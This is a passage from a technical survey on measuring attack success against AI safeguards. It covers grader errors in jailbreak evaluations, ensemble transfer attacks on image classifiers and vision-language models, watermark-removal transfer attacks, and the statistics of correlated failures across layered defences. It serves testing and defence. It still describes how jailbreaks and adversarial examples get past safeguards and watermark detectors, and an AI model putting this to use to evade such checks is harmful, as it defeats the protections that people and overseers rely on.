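To check for such problems, one author labelled 618 responses, mostly cases where the grader had been inconsistent or had refused to answer. The author counted more successes than the grader. Replacing the grader's verdicts with these labels lowered the control value to 0.594 and left none of the fifteen pairs above it, so the main conclusion didn't change.

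The grader's refusals were a less obvious source of error. It declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that 167 of those were successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grading errors on a single success rate. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

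TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one example, attacks on two targets both succeed 50% of the time, and the grader grades 80% of the responses from each correctly. The measured success rates can still be 60% and 46%, if the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first target, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Equal overall accuracy on two targets is therefore not enough to make a comparison between them fair.

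### False successes over many attempts

A union rate is especially sensitive to false positives because one mistake is enough to count a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues, whose October 2026 study compares eight attacks, tested this with no attack at all. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in its original wording and collected 100 responses. The share of requests with a success depended on how they graded the responses:

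| Grading | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Language-model grader | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. For every request, at least one of the 100 responses lacked such a phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. The classifier's figure isn't strictly comparable, because the classifier judged only one response per request, which a separate scorer had chosen.

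Keyword matching also produced the largest disagreement in the main tests. An attack based on translation scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the language-model grader. On one target, 31 of 50 selected responses merely translated the request back into English.

Even a fairly accurate grader can have this problem. Suppose that no attempt ever succeeds and the grader wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes, independently each time. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

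1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

The union rate is then 87%, although the true rate is zero. Even if every attack on a request fails, one will usually appear to succeed eventually, so a forecast based on such data may miss that some requests are immune.

This calculation also assumes that grading errors are independent. If the grader errs on only 10% of requests, and is wrong 20% of the time on those, its average false-positive rate is still 2%. But the share of requests with at least one false positive can never exceed 10%, however many attempts there are. Treating grading errors as independent can therefore overstate their effect over many attempts, just as treating an attack's failures as independent overstates its success.

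Some evidence suggests that grading errors cluster. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with more than 6,000 human labels of responses to jailbreaks. The graders' accuracy varied greatly between requests, and a grader was much more likely to be wrong about a response when the other three were wrong. Requiring two graders to agree, as Biroli did, is therefore less effective than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two graders with false-positive rates of 2% would both be wrong on 0.04% of failures, and the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts would fall from 87% to 4%.

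False positives also do the most damage on the hardest requests. If an attempt succeeds with probability θ and the grader catches every real success, the chance that a flagged response is real is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × FPR)

With a false-positive rate of 2%, a flagged response has a 93% chance of being a real success when θ is 0.2, but only a 5% chance when θ is 0.001. Further attempts don't improve these odds for any one flagged response. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for programs that a language model keeps rewriting until they pass imperfect tests.

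One way to correct for false positives is to multiply the measured success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this correction moved Best-of-N jailbreaking from the highest success rate of the attacks tested to the lowest. The correction is only approximate for a union rate, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with only one.

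The paper also recommends sampling until the grader has flagged several responses to the same request. If half of all flagged responses are real successes and the grader's errors are independent, five flagged responses will include at least one real success 97% of the time. If the grader is consistently wrong about that request, five flagged responses are no better evidence than one.

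## Attacking several dependent surrogates at once

In the comparisons so far, each surrogate or method produced its own outcome. An ensemble attack combines the surrogates earlier, while it is building the adversarial example. With N surrogates, it looks for the altered input x that maximises their average loss,

(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x), y)

among all inputs within a set distance of the original. Here fᵢ is the i-th surrogate, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. A targeted attack instead minimises the average loss for the label the attacker wants. Either way, the attacker ends up with one example instead of N, so there is no union rate to calculate, only the chance that this one example works on the target.

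### Surrogates as training data

An ensemble attack chooses an example because it fools the surrogates, so the example's success on them is weak evidence that it will fool a new model. Suppose every alteration of a photograph has a 0.1 probability of fooling any given model, independently across models and alterations. Each alteration then fools all three surrogates with probability 0.001. An attacker who tries 1,000 alterations has a 63% chance of finding one that fools all three, but that alteration still has only a 10% chance of fooling a fourth model.

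If the three surrogates are copies of one model, about 100 of the 1,000 alterations fool all three, and the attacker learns nothing from the two extra copies. With ten unrelated surrogates, the same search would almost certainly find no alteration that fools all of them. Finding one would be good evidence that some alterations transfer better than others.

The same problem arises when someone judges a classifier by its accuracy on its own training data. The surrogates correspond to the training data, the adversarial example to the trained model, and held-out models to the test set. In one test, Yao and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack VGG-16, Inception-V3 and Visformer together. The examples succeeded on 88.9% to 99.9% of images against these three classifiers, with an average of 95%, and on 37.3% to 76.8% against five others, with an average of 60%.

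### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues turn this analogy into a theory. Let L(x) be the average loss of an altered input x over a whole population of models, including the target, and let x* be the permitted input with the highest average loss. The transferability error of x is

TE(x) = L(x*) − L(x)

An error of zero means that no permitted alteration has a higher average loss. The attack may still fail, because even the best alteration may fool few models if the population is robust.

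With a squared-error loss, L(x) splits into two parts:

L(x) = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var(f(x))

Here f̄(x) is the models' average output. The first part, which the paper calls vulnerability, is the loss of that average output. The second, diversity, is the variance of the outputs across models. Eckhardt and Lee used the same identity, but they took the variance across inputs rather than across models that receive the same input.

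Both parts reduce the transferability error, so Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The formula supports this advice only indirectly, because its variance is over the whole population and the choice of surrogates matters only through the example they produce.

A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean that an example fools more models. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a negative output counts as an error. If every model outputs −0.5, vulnerability is 2.25, diversity is zero and the example fools every model. If half the models output −1.1 and half output 0.1, vulnerability is still 2.25, but diversity is 0.36. The second example has the lower transferability error but fools only half the models.

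For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image datasets. The networks were either fully connected or convolutional, with one to three layers of that type, and each was trained with one of three kinds of image transformation and one of three strengths of regularization. The target was a ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network. Over a 20-step attack, the loss and the success rate rose together, while the variance was only about a tenth as large as the loss.

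They then increased the number of surrogates to as many as 18, and the success rate rose again. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as they added models, but diversity was only about a hundredth the size of vulnerability, so the fall had little effect. These results provide little evidence about whether diversity helps. Because they added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones, some of the improvement may come from surrogates that resemble the target more closely, not from having more of them.

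### How dependence enters the bound

The attacker can't compute L(x), only the average loss on the surrogates. If these two averages never differ by more than Δ for any input, the transferability error is at most 2Δ. Standard learning theory limits such a gap by assuming independent training examples. Surrogates trained for similar tasks may not be independent, so Yao and colleagues use a method that allows for dependence. Their theorem has an adjustable parameter, and when it is set to 2, the bound is

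TE ≤ 4R + β√((18 ln H + 36 ln(4√2/δ)) / N)

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the surrogates, and β is the highest value the loss can take.

R measures how freely the attacker can exploit quirks of particular surrogates. When the surrogates are split at random into two groups, there is a limit to how far a single input can raise the loss on one group while keeping it low on the other. R is the average of this limit over many such splits, divided by N. For fully connected networks, the paper shows that R is at most a constant divided by √N, and that the constant is smaller for networks with smaller weights.

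H is a Hellinger integral, which compares the surrogates' joint distribution with the product of their separate distributions. If each surrogate has a finite number of possible parameter settings,

H = Σₐ P(a)² / Q(a)

where a is a combination of settings for all N surrogates, P(a) is its actual probability, and Q(a) is the probability it would have if the surrogates were independent. Under independence P equals Q, so H is 1 and ln H is zero. Otherwise H is greater than 1. Applied to two columns of 0s and 1s, the same formula gives 1 + φ².

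If the surrogates are copies of one model, which is equally likely to have any of t settings, H is t^(N−1) for N copies. The term 18 ln H / N then approaches 18 ln t as N grows, instead of shrinking to zero. Even with only two possible settings, the bound is always above β, the largest possible error, so adding copies never produces a useful guarantee.

If the parameters are continuous, the theorem doesn't apply to exact copies, because it requires that any event with zero probability under independence also has zero probability in reality. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being identical, but a model and its copy are certain to be identical. Stored parameters have finite precision, which avoids this problem, but a network has so many possible parameter settings that the bound would be useless.

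Dependence among only some surrogates can be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, f(N) of the N surrogates are fixed and the rest vary freely. The dependence then adds a term proportional to f(N)/N under the square root, which approaches zero as N grows if f(N) grows more slowly than N, as ln N does. The paper also describes the remaining surrogates as sampled from the fixed ones. If that meant copying them, H would be much larger than the example allows.

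H describes how the surrogates' parameters are related, which is different from the correlation between their failures. For the digit networks of Katzir and Elovici, H is 1 if one treats the training data as fixed and the random starting weights as independent, yet φ between two of them was about 0.44. Conversely, some of the vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested shared most of their components, but image jailbreaks didn't transfer between them.

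The bound is also very loose. With independent surrogates and 95% confidence, its second term alone exceeds β unless N is at least 171. Changing the adjustable parameter lowers this minimum to 92 at best. The experiment used only 18 surrogates, so the bound rules nothing out there. It shows which quantities matter but can't give the probability that an attack on a particular input will succeed.

### A target from a different population

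Yao and colleagues allow the surrogates to depend on one another but draw the target from the same population. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, instead draw surrogates independently from one distribution and the target from another. Their example is an attacker who uses a ResNet-50 against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture and different training.

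Their result is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee that usually limits the gap between training error and test error. They define risk as the attack's expected loss, so a lower value is better for the attacker. In the simplest version, with losses between 0 and 1,

target risk ≤ highest surrogate risk nearby + D + confidence term

The first term is the highest average loss across the surrogates for any input close to the adversarial example. It is low if small further changes don't spoil the attack, so the paper recommends looking for a "flat" minimum.

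D measures the differences between the target and surrogate populations that matter to the attacker. It is the largest difference between an input's average risk on the two populations, among all permitted inputs whose risk on the surrogate population is below a chosen limit. If an attack has a risk of 0.05 on the surrogate population and D is 0.6, its risk on the target population can be as high as 0.65.

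This part of the bound is almost true by definition, because D is the largest gap that could occur. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can't calculate D without access to the target population. They use the bound as a reason to pick surrogates with varied vulnerabilities, hoping to cover whatever the target turns out to be.

The confidence term shrinks as the number of surrogates grows, but it increases with the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. For an image this size, if the radius of the neighbourhood in the first term equals the limit on each value's change, the confidence term stays above 1 until the attacker has about 26,000 surrogates. A wider neighbourhood reduces the number of surrogates needed but makes the first term harder to keep low.

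The independence assumption is also doubtful for real surrogates. An attacker who downloads ten classifiers gets models trained on the same public dataset, and their developers sometimes adapted one another's designs. Transfer attacks usually involve both dependent surrogates and a target from a different population, and neither theorem covers that combination.

### Success rate and number of surrogates

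Experiments give a more direct picture of what extra surrogates add. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 image classifiers with a wide range of architectures and attacked random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They made targeted examples from 100 photographs, with five target labels and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, and tested them on seven held-out classifiers. The success rate roughly followed

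ASR = a · log N + C

The slope a depended on the target classifier, and classifiers with the same architecture had the same slope. The constant C also depended on the target label and the attack settings.

On a straight line in log N, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same number of percentage points. The table compares an invented line of this kind with the independence formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, both starting at 10%.

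| Surrogates | Gains 10 points per doubling | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 30% | 34.4% |
| 8 | 40% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 50% | 81.5% |
| 32 | 60% | 96.6% |
| 64 | 70% | 99.9% |

The two columns describe different attacks. The independence formula applies when an attacker builds a separate example on each of N surrogates, sends all N examples to the target and needs only one to work. The logarithmic line applies when the attacker sends a single example built on all N surrogates. A slowly rising curve for this ensemble attack is therefore not evidence that separate attempts would be correlated, but it does show that the independence formula is the wrong way to predict the ensemble attack's success.

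The logarithmic law can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually predicts success rates above 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues reduced the permitted change to 2/255, since the success rate otherwise reached its ceiling too quickly to show a trend.

The fit is also less precise than one would expect of a "law". The fitted success rates have mean squared errors between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so they are typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points. A success rate near 50% measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of 5 points, so much of the scatter could be sampling noise, and a somewhat curved relationship might fit just as well.

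With few surrogates, the success rate varied greatly depending on which ones the attack used. This variation has to fall as N approaches 64, because the pool contains only 64 models. Two random sets of 32 share 16 members on average, and there is only one possible set of 64. The results therefore don't show how much the success rate would change if an attacker started with a different pool.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with independent surrogates, the gap between the example's average loss and the lowest possible one eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They caution that their surrogates aren't independent and that the theorem doesn't directly explain the measured curve. With the MI-FGSM attack, the gradients of many surrogates increasingly cancelled one another out, and the success rate rose more slowly than with methods designed to reduce such conflicts.

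#### Some goals are harder for every target

Even with a strong ensemble of surrogates, the same target label can be hard to achieve across many models. Liu and colleagues built examples on 12 CLIP models, which link images with text, and tested them on nine language models that accept images. An attack counted as successful if the model's description mentioned the object the attacker had chosen. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the success rate against GPT-4o was 99% for "cat" but only 52% for "car". "Car" was the hardest of the five labels for all nine models.

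This pattern alone makes the targets' failures correlated. Averaged over the labels, attacks succeeded on 85.6% of attempts against GPT-4o and 73.2% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 62.7% for attacks that fool both. Even if outcomes were independent within each label, the joint rate would be 65.5% and φ would be 0.18. Differences between photographs would probably raise both the joint rate and φ further.

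### Similar and diverse surrogates

Adding surrogates usually also adds variety. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the number at four and varied the architectures, attacking either four classifiers from one architecture family or one from each of four families. The averages below leave out two of their eight targets, a VGG and a DenseNet, because these were also surrogates in two of the ensembles.

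| Surrogates | Average success on the other six targets |
|---|---|
| Four VGG models | 55.2% |
| Four ResNet models | 65.6% |
| Four DPN models | 67.4% |
| Four DenseNet models | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 71.9% |

The mixed set did better than any single family. If only the surrogates' average strength mattered, its expected score would be about 64.5%, the average of the other four rows, so variety probably helped. But its lead over the DenseNets was only two points, and the surrogate taken from each family may have been better than its family's average. A defender who tested only the four VGG models would have underestimated the attack by almost 17 points, and most of that difference could come from choosing a weak family.

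Yang and colleagues also tested a selective ensemble attack, which picks a few surrogates at random from a larger pool at each step instead of using the same ones throughout. With MI-FGSM, a fixed set of four surrogates had an average success rate of 72.6%, and all 20 available models together had 93.2%. Picking four of the 20 at each step gave 88.4% with about the same computation as the fixed four. In a version with two models per step, the attack did slightly better when it avoided reusing models (85.5% compared with 83.5%).

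From 4 to 20 surrogates, the success rate rises by about nine percentage points per doubling. At that rate, it would reach 100% with about 34 surrogates. But when Yang and colleagues increased the pool for the selective attack from 4 to 40 models, the success rate rose more slowly after 20, though it was still rising at 40. A logarithmic line fitted to small ensembles is therefore unreliable for much larger ones.

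Two targeted versions of their selective attack, using two or three of four surrogates per step, succeeded on 99.2% and 99.1% of images against the surrogates themselves. Against four defended targets, the two versions had average success rates of 30.4% and 33.1%. Again, no one could have predicted either rate, or told which version was better, from the surrogate results alone.

### Correlation with the target in watermark removal

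The bounds on ensemble attacks by Yao and by Zheng and colleagues apply to average losses. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the probability of a particular outcome, using the correlation between surrogates and target. The watermark is a string of bits that an image generator hides in each picture so that a decoder can recognise the picture as AI-generated. The attacker trains their own watermark decoders as surrogates and alters the picture until those decoders read the wrong bits.

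Hu and colleagues model one bit at a time and take the surrogates' readings of the altered picture as given. They use the correlation between the target and the surrogates to derive the probability that the alteration flips the target's reading of the bit. They then use this probability to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the target still reads the bit correctly.

A flip probability alone doesn't fix the result, because flipping a wrong reading makes it right. Suppose a decoder reads a bit correctly 95% of the time before the alteration, and the alteration flips the reading 80% of the time. If only correct readings flip, the decoder is right afterwards 15% of the time. If all the wrong readings flip as well as some correct ones, it is right 25% of the time. For an initial accuracy b and a flip probability q, the accuracy afterwards is at most

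1 − |b + q − 1|

The upper limit in the watermark theorem has the same algebraic form. The range comes from not knowing how two events overlap, as with the limits on joint rates.

To compare the theory with experiments, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 test images to estimate what they call unperturbed similarity, transfer similarity and attack strength. They then averaged the theoretical limits over all the bits. The target decoder's measured accuracy usually fell between these averaged limits. They attribute the few exceptions to estimation error from using only 1,000 images.

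This is a useful check on the model, but an attacker couldn't make the same forecast, because measuring the correlation between the surrogates and the target requires the target's readings, and the attacker has no access to the target in this setting. They would have to assume a correlation or estimate one from other decoders, which might resemble the surrogates more than the target does.

The chance of escaping detection depends on how the bit errors are correlated, so it can't be calculated from the probabilities for the separate bits, even if those are exact. The detector in the study flags a picture if the share of matching bits is very high or very low, with cutoffs of about 83% and 17% for a 30-bit watermark. Suppose the target reads each bit correctly with probability 0.5, which makes the average accuracy 50% however the errors are correlated. If the bits are independent, about half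 of them match and the picture almost always escapes. If the bits are always all right or all wrong together, the detector catches every picture.

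## Estimating the risk to an unseen target

Because nobody can test a model against the surrogates and methods that a future attacker will choose, a tester can instead build a success matrix from the models and methods available now and treat it as a sample. The following procedure does this without assuming that any columns are independent.

1. Write down which probability is wanted and what the attacker can do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker with full access to the surrogate and none to the target, who can't adapt the adversarial example to the target. An attacker who can watch the target's answers and try again has a different chance of success.
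2. Record the outcome of every attempt on every input, including the failures. Nobody can recover the overlap from averages later.
3. Compute the observed union as each method is added, in an order fixed beforehand or chosen on separate inputs. An order chosen after seeing the results makes the first few methods look better than they would on new inputs. Repeated runs of one method serve as a control.
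4. Hold out whole model families, because a close relative of a surrogate is a poor stand-in for an unfamiliar target.
5. To measure uncertainty, resample whole inputs and whole model families. Single cells of the matrix aren't separate pieces of evidence.
6. Report the limits that hold under any dependence next to the estimate. They show how much the estimate relies on the measured overlap, which may differ on the real target.

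### Ten inputs and three methods

Suppose a tester tries three methods on ten inputs against one held-out model:

| Input | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Methods 1 and 3 succeed on exactly the same inputs.

| Quantity | Independence estimate | Observed | Limits under any dependence |
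|---|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 0.657 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| All three succeed | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |

The first row applies to an attacker who can send all three examples, and there multiplication overstates the risk. If the columns were instead three models that a defender runs side by side, the relevant figure would be the joint rate in the second row, which multiplication would understate by a factor of seven.

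The union is 0.3 with method 1 alone, stays at 0.3 when method 3 is added, and rises to 0.4 when method 2 is then added. A tester who stopped after methods 1 and 3 might conclude that further methods are useless. The union averaged over all orders is 0.3 for one method, 0.367 for two and 0.4 for three. Forecasting the union for more attempts than the matrix contains requires a model, such as the Beta distribution for repeated runs of one method.

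With only ten inputs, the union could vary widely by chance. To measure how widely, the tester can draw ten rows at random with replacement, recompute the union, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results run from 0.1 to 0.7, which includes the independence estimate. With 100 inputs in the same proportions, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes that estimate.

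Each draw has to take a whole row. If the tester resampled each column separately, successes that had fallen on the same input would land on different ones. This would reintroduce the independence assumption, and the resampled unions would average 0.657.

Treating cells as independent also makes ordinary averages look too precise. The average success rate over the 30 cells is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.084 if all the cells are independent but 0.129 if only the ten rows are.

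Very low joint rates are hard to establish this way. If no attack gets past every safeguard in a test of 1,000 inputs, the true joint rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A defender who claims a rate of one in ten billion is relying on an assumption that a test of this size can't check.

### Holding out model families

The compute needed to test every surrogate against every target grows quickly with the number of models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) had 72 classifiers available, which would have made 72 × 72 combinations. It instead tested eight surrogates from four families on 16 targets, partly to find out whether attacks transfer better within a family. A tester with limited compute can likewise spread the tests across families.

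Whether to keep a relative of the target among the surrogates depends on what the attacker is likely to know. If the target is an adapted version of a public model, the attacker may well have that model, and leaving it out would understate the risk. If the target's origin is secret, the result without relatives is more relevant. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can report both results.

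Shared components raise the same issue. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares visual encoders while keeping the language model and the part that connects it to the encoder fixed. This is a sensible way to find out whether the encoders share weaknesses, but the resulting success rate applies to an attacker whose surrogate matches the target in everything except the encoder.

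The number of families limits how much a tester can infer about a new one. Suppose a tester has 20 held-out models, five from each of four families. The union is 20% for every model in the first family, 30% in the second, 60% in the third and 70% in the fourth. The average is 45%, with a standard error of about 5 points if each model counts as a separate observation, but about 12 points if each family does.

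Even the larger figure describes uncertainty about an average, but the target is a single model. If it comes from a fifth family, its rate could easily be 20% or 70%. With so few families, resampling gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty, so listing the result for each family is more informative.

### Predicting risk from model similarity

Cox and Bunzel propose choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target and then using regression to estimate the risk. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

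Both networks process the same set of images. For a layer in each network, one computes how similar the activations are for every pair of images, which gives two tables of similarities. After centring the tables so that their rows and columns average zero, one compares them:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩⟨L, L⟩)

K and L are the centred tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose a layer's activation is a single number, and four images produce 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the first network. If the same images produce 2, 2, −2 and −2 in the second, CKA is 1, because both networks separate the first two images from the last two. CKA is 0.33 if the second network's values are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and 0 if they are 1, −1, 1 and −1.

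Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, and preferably at least five. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or more with the target, and at least one a CKA of about 0.35 or less. These thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean of earlier measurements, in which pairs of convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 2% of pairs lie beyond each threshold, so a tester may find no suitable surrogate for a given target.

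CKA requires the target's internal activations, which a model's owner can supply but an outsider can't. Cox and Bunzel have owners in mind. CKA also requires a trained network, but they would like to estimate risk during the design stage, so they suggest developing a similarity measure based on architecture alone.

#### The evidence for the regression

The proposal would estimate risk by regression but gives no fitted equation and reports no experiment. Its main support is Klause and Bunzel's *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They tested 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately, on 20 convolutional networks. They then trained a decision tree to predict the transfer success rate from the similarity between the two networks and the number of layers in each.

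| Attacks | Squared error compared with always predicting the mean | Predictions within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% lower | 96% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 95% lower | 74% |
| C&W, targeted | 98% lower | 91% |
| C&W, untargeted | 94% lower | 71% |
| All attacks, targeted | 2% higher | 8% |
| All attacks, untargeted | 25% higher | 4% |

The tree did very well on two groups of attacks but worse than a constant guess on all attacks together. "Black-box" here means methods that don't use the gradients of the network they attack, so the black-box results aren't evidence that the tree works for an unseen target. On untargeted PGD and FGSM, the gradient attacks whose success varied most between networks, the tree's error was 19% higher than the constant guess's.

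Klause and Bunzel trained the tree on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The 20 networks form 380 ordered pairs, so almost every network in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs. The layer counts are probably enough to tell many of the networks apart, so the tree could have learned the usual success rate for each target without using similarity. Testing it on a family of networks it had not seen would be much more demanding. Holding out the six VGG networks, for example, would remove 198 of the 380 pairs from training.

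Klause and Bunzel couldn't explain the tree's accuracy. SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but the success rate for that pair was among the lowest. Klause and Bunzel describe the relationship between similarity and success rate as inconsistent and call for more research. Cox and Bunzel are less cautious and write that Klause and Bunzel's work showed CKA to be effective for estimating black-box success rates.

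The success rates look odd because attacks averaged 87% on the network they were built on, but the C&W, DeepFool, Square and Boundary attacks averaged 92% to 94% on other networks. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that C&W's minimal alterations transferred poorly, but in these results PGD and FGSM, which make larger changes, had the lowest transfer rates.

This pattern would make sense if the transfer figures were the share of images that the target still classified correctly, but that is only a guess, because the paper calls them success rates. This reading would also explain why the tree did so well on some attacks. If an attack hardly transfers, the target's accuracy is nearly the same whichever surrogate the attacker used, so it can be predicted from the target alone.

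Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, using five image networks and FGSM. They fitted a low-dimensional map to the surrogate's feature vectors, the lists of numbers it computes to describe each image. They then placed the target's feature vectors on the same map and measured the distance between the two sets. The correlation between shared features and attack success was 0.56, so similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in success.

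The method needs the target's feature vectors, though not its weights or architecture. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal those vectors. The distance also varied with the image dataset, and for one pair of networks it was 0.09, 0.12 or 0.22.

#### Dependence between surrogates

The similarity thresholds don't account for dependence between surrogates, because two surrogates can each have a CKA of 0.35 with the target and still be near-copies of each other. Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible to map where the surrogates' vulnerable regions overlap, so they use similarity to the target instead.

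Mapping the full space of possible alterations is probably infeasible because it is enormous. But a tester can still measure how often attacks from two surrogates succeed on the same sample of inputs. This takes one column of the success matrix per surrogate, from attacks the tester would have to run anyway.

Even a perfect regression would not remove the problem, because it predicts each method's success rate separately. In the ten-input example, it would return 0.3 for each of the three methods. The tester would still have to choose a value between 0.3 and 0.9 for the share of inputs on which at least one method succeeds.

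### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often add a common-cause term to the product of failure rates. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes every component fail at once. If k components each fail with a small probability p, the joint failure rate is approximately

joint ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

*PTC's Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, describes an even simpler version that keeps only the first term, ignoring multiple independent failures. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook lists the beta-factor model alongside two alternatives, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models.

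Adding a common-cause term improves on plain multiplication, but the result then depends almost entirely on β. For ten safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, plain multiplication gives a joint miss rate of one in ten billion. With the common-cause term, the rate is about one in 1,000 if β is 1% and about one in 100 if β is 10%. The second term, which covers independent failures, is negligible in both cases.

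The model also assumes a particular kind of dependence. Suppose ten models are each fooled on 20% of inputs, with a φ of 0.25 between every pair. Choosing β to match these figures reproduces the earlier population in which attacks always succeed on one input in 17, so the rate at which all ten models are fooled on the same input is 0.059. That rate was 0.00005 in the population where half the inputs are immune, even though the individual success rates and φ are the same.

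The model can't represent negative dependence, because β can't be less than zero. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* generalises a related model of hardware redundancy and shows that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller found the same possibility for software.

#### Where β would come from

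Engineers can estimate β for a power plant from records of past failures. Pumps and valves fail from wear, faulty maintenance or shared design flaws, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for a prompt that gets past every safeguard. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past all ten safeguards, the joint rate for random prompts is 0.001, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time. The value of β therefore depends on the attacker's effort and knowledge as well as on the safeguards.

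Security researchers have long debated how far such models apply to security. The Shostack + Friends blog post *Reliability and Security* (2004) reports Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults, but that flaws attackers exploit need different protection. In *Redundancy and diversity in security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini defend a probabilistic approach and argue that some basic lessons from reliability carry over. In the later *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini include the adversary's effort in the model.

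These positions are compatible. A probability of joint failure can be meaningful when there is an attacker, provided it refers to a stated kind of attacker. A value of β taken from accidental failures doesn't refer to one.

*CivicShield*, a proposal for government chatbots, sets β at no more than 0.15 because about one of the eight attack families it lists works regardless of how a safeguard detects attacks. But the share of families that work this way doesn't measure how often attackers will use them, because attackers don't choose families at random. An attacker who knows about that family can use it for every attack.

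### Interpolating between independence and the worst layer

*CivicShield* also uses a formula that moves gradually from independence to complete correlation:

P = P_independent^(1−ρ) × P_worst^ρ

P_independent is the product of the layers' bypass rates, P_worst is the bypass rate of the worst layer, and ρ runs from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a heuristic and says someone still needs to measure the correlation.

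If ρ is read as an ordinary correlation coefficient, the formula gives the wrong answer even for two layers. With both bypass rates at 0.2 and ρ at 0.25, the formula gives 0.04^0.75 × 0.2^0.25 = 0.060. The exact joint bypass rate for a correlation coefficient (φ) of 0.25 is 0.080.

The error can grow with the number of layers. For ten layers at the same rates, the formula gives about 0.000004. The true value is 14 times as large for the population with easy and hard halves, and about 15,000 times as large for the one in which attacks always succeed on one input in 17.

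When the layers' bypass rates differ, the formula can also give an impossibly high joint rate. *CivicShield* applies it to four layers with estimated bypass rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. The joint rate can't exceed the lowest of these, 5%. But if "worst" means the layer that is easiest to bypass, the formula gives 30% when ρ is 1.

The paper's printed results don't match its formula. For ρ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the paper reports joint rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, but putting the four estimates into the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. The 8.2% rate is above the 5% limit, so no form of dependence between the layers could produce it.

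The same paper's data make the interpolation unnecessary for the layers it simulated. On 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, a filter based on meaning missed 29.1% and an anomaly detector missed 83.2%. A third layer, which looks for known patterns, caught none of the requests. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that 24.2% of the requests would get past all three layers, but 28.8% did. Adding the anomaly detector to the filter based on meaning therefore caught only one more of the 416 requests.
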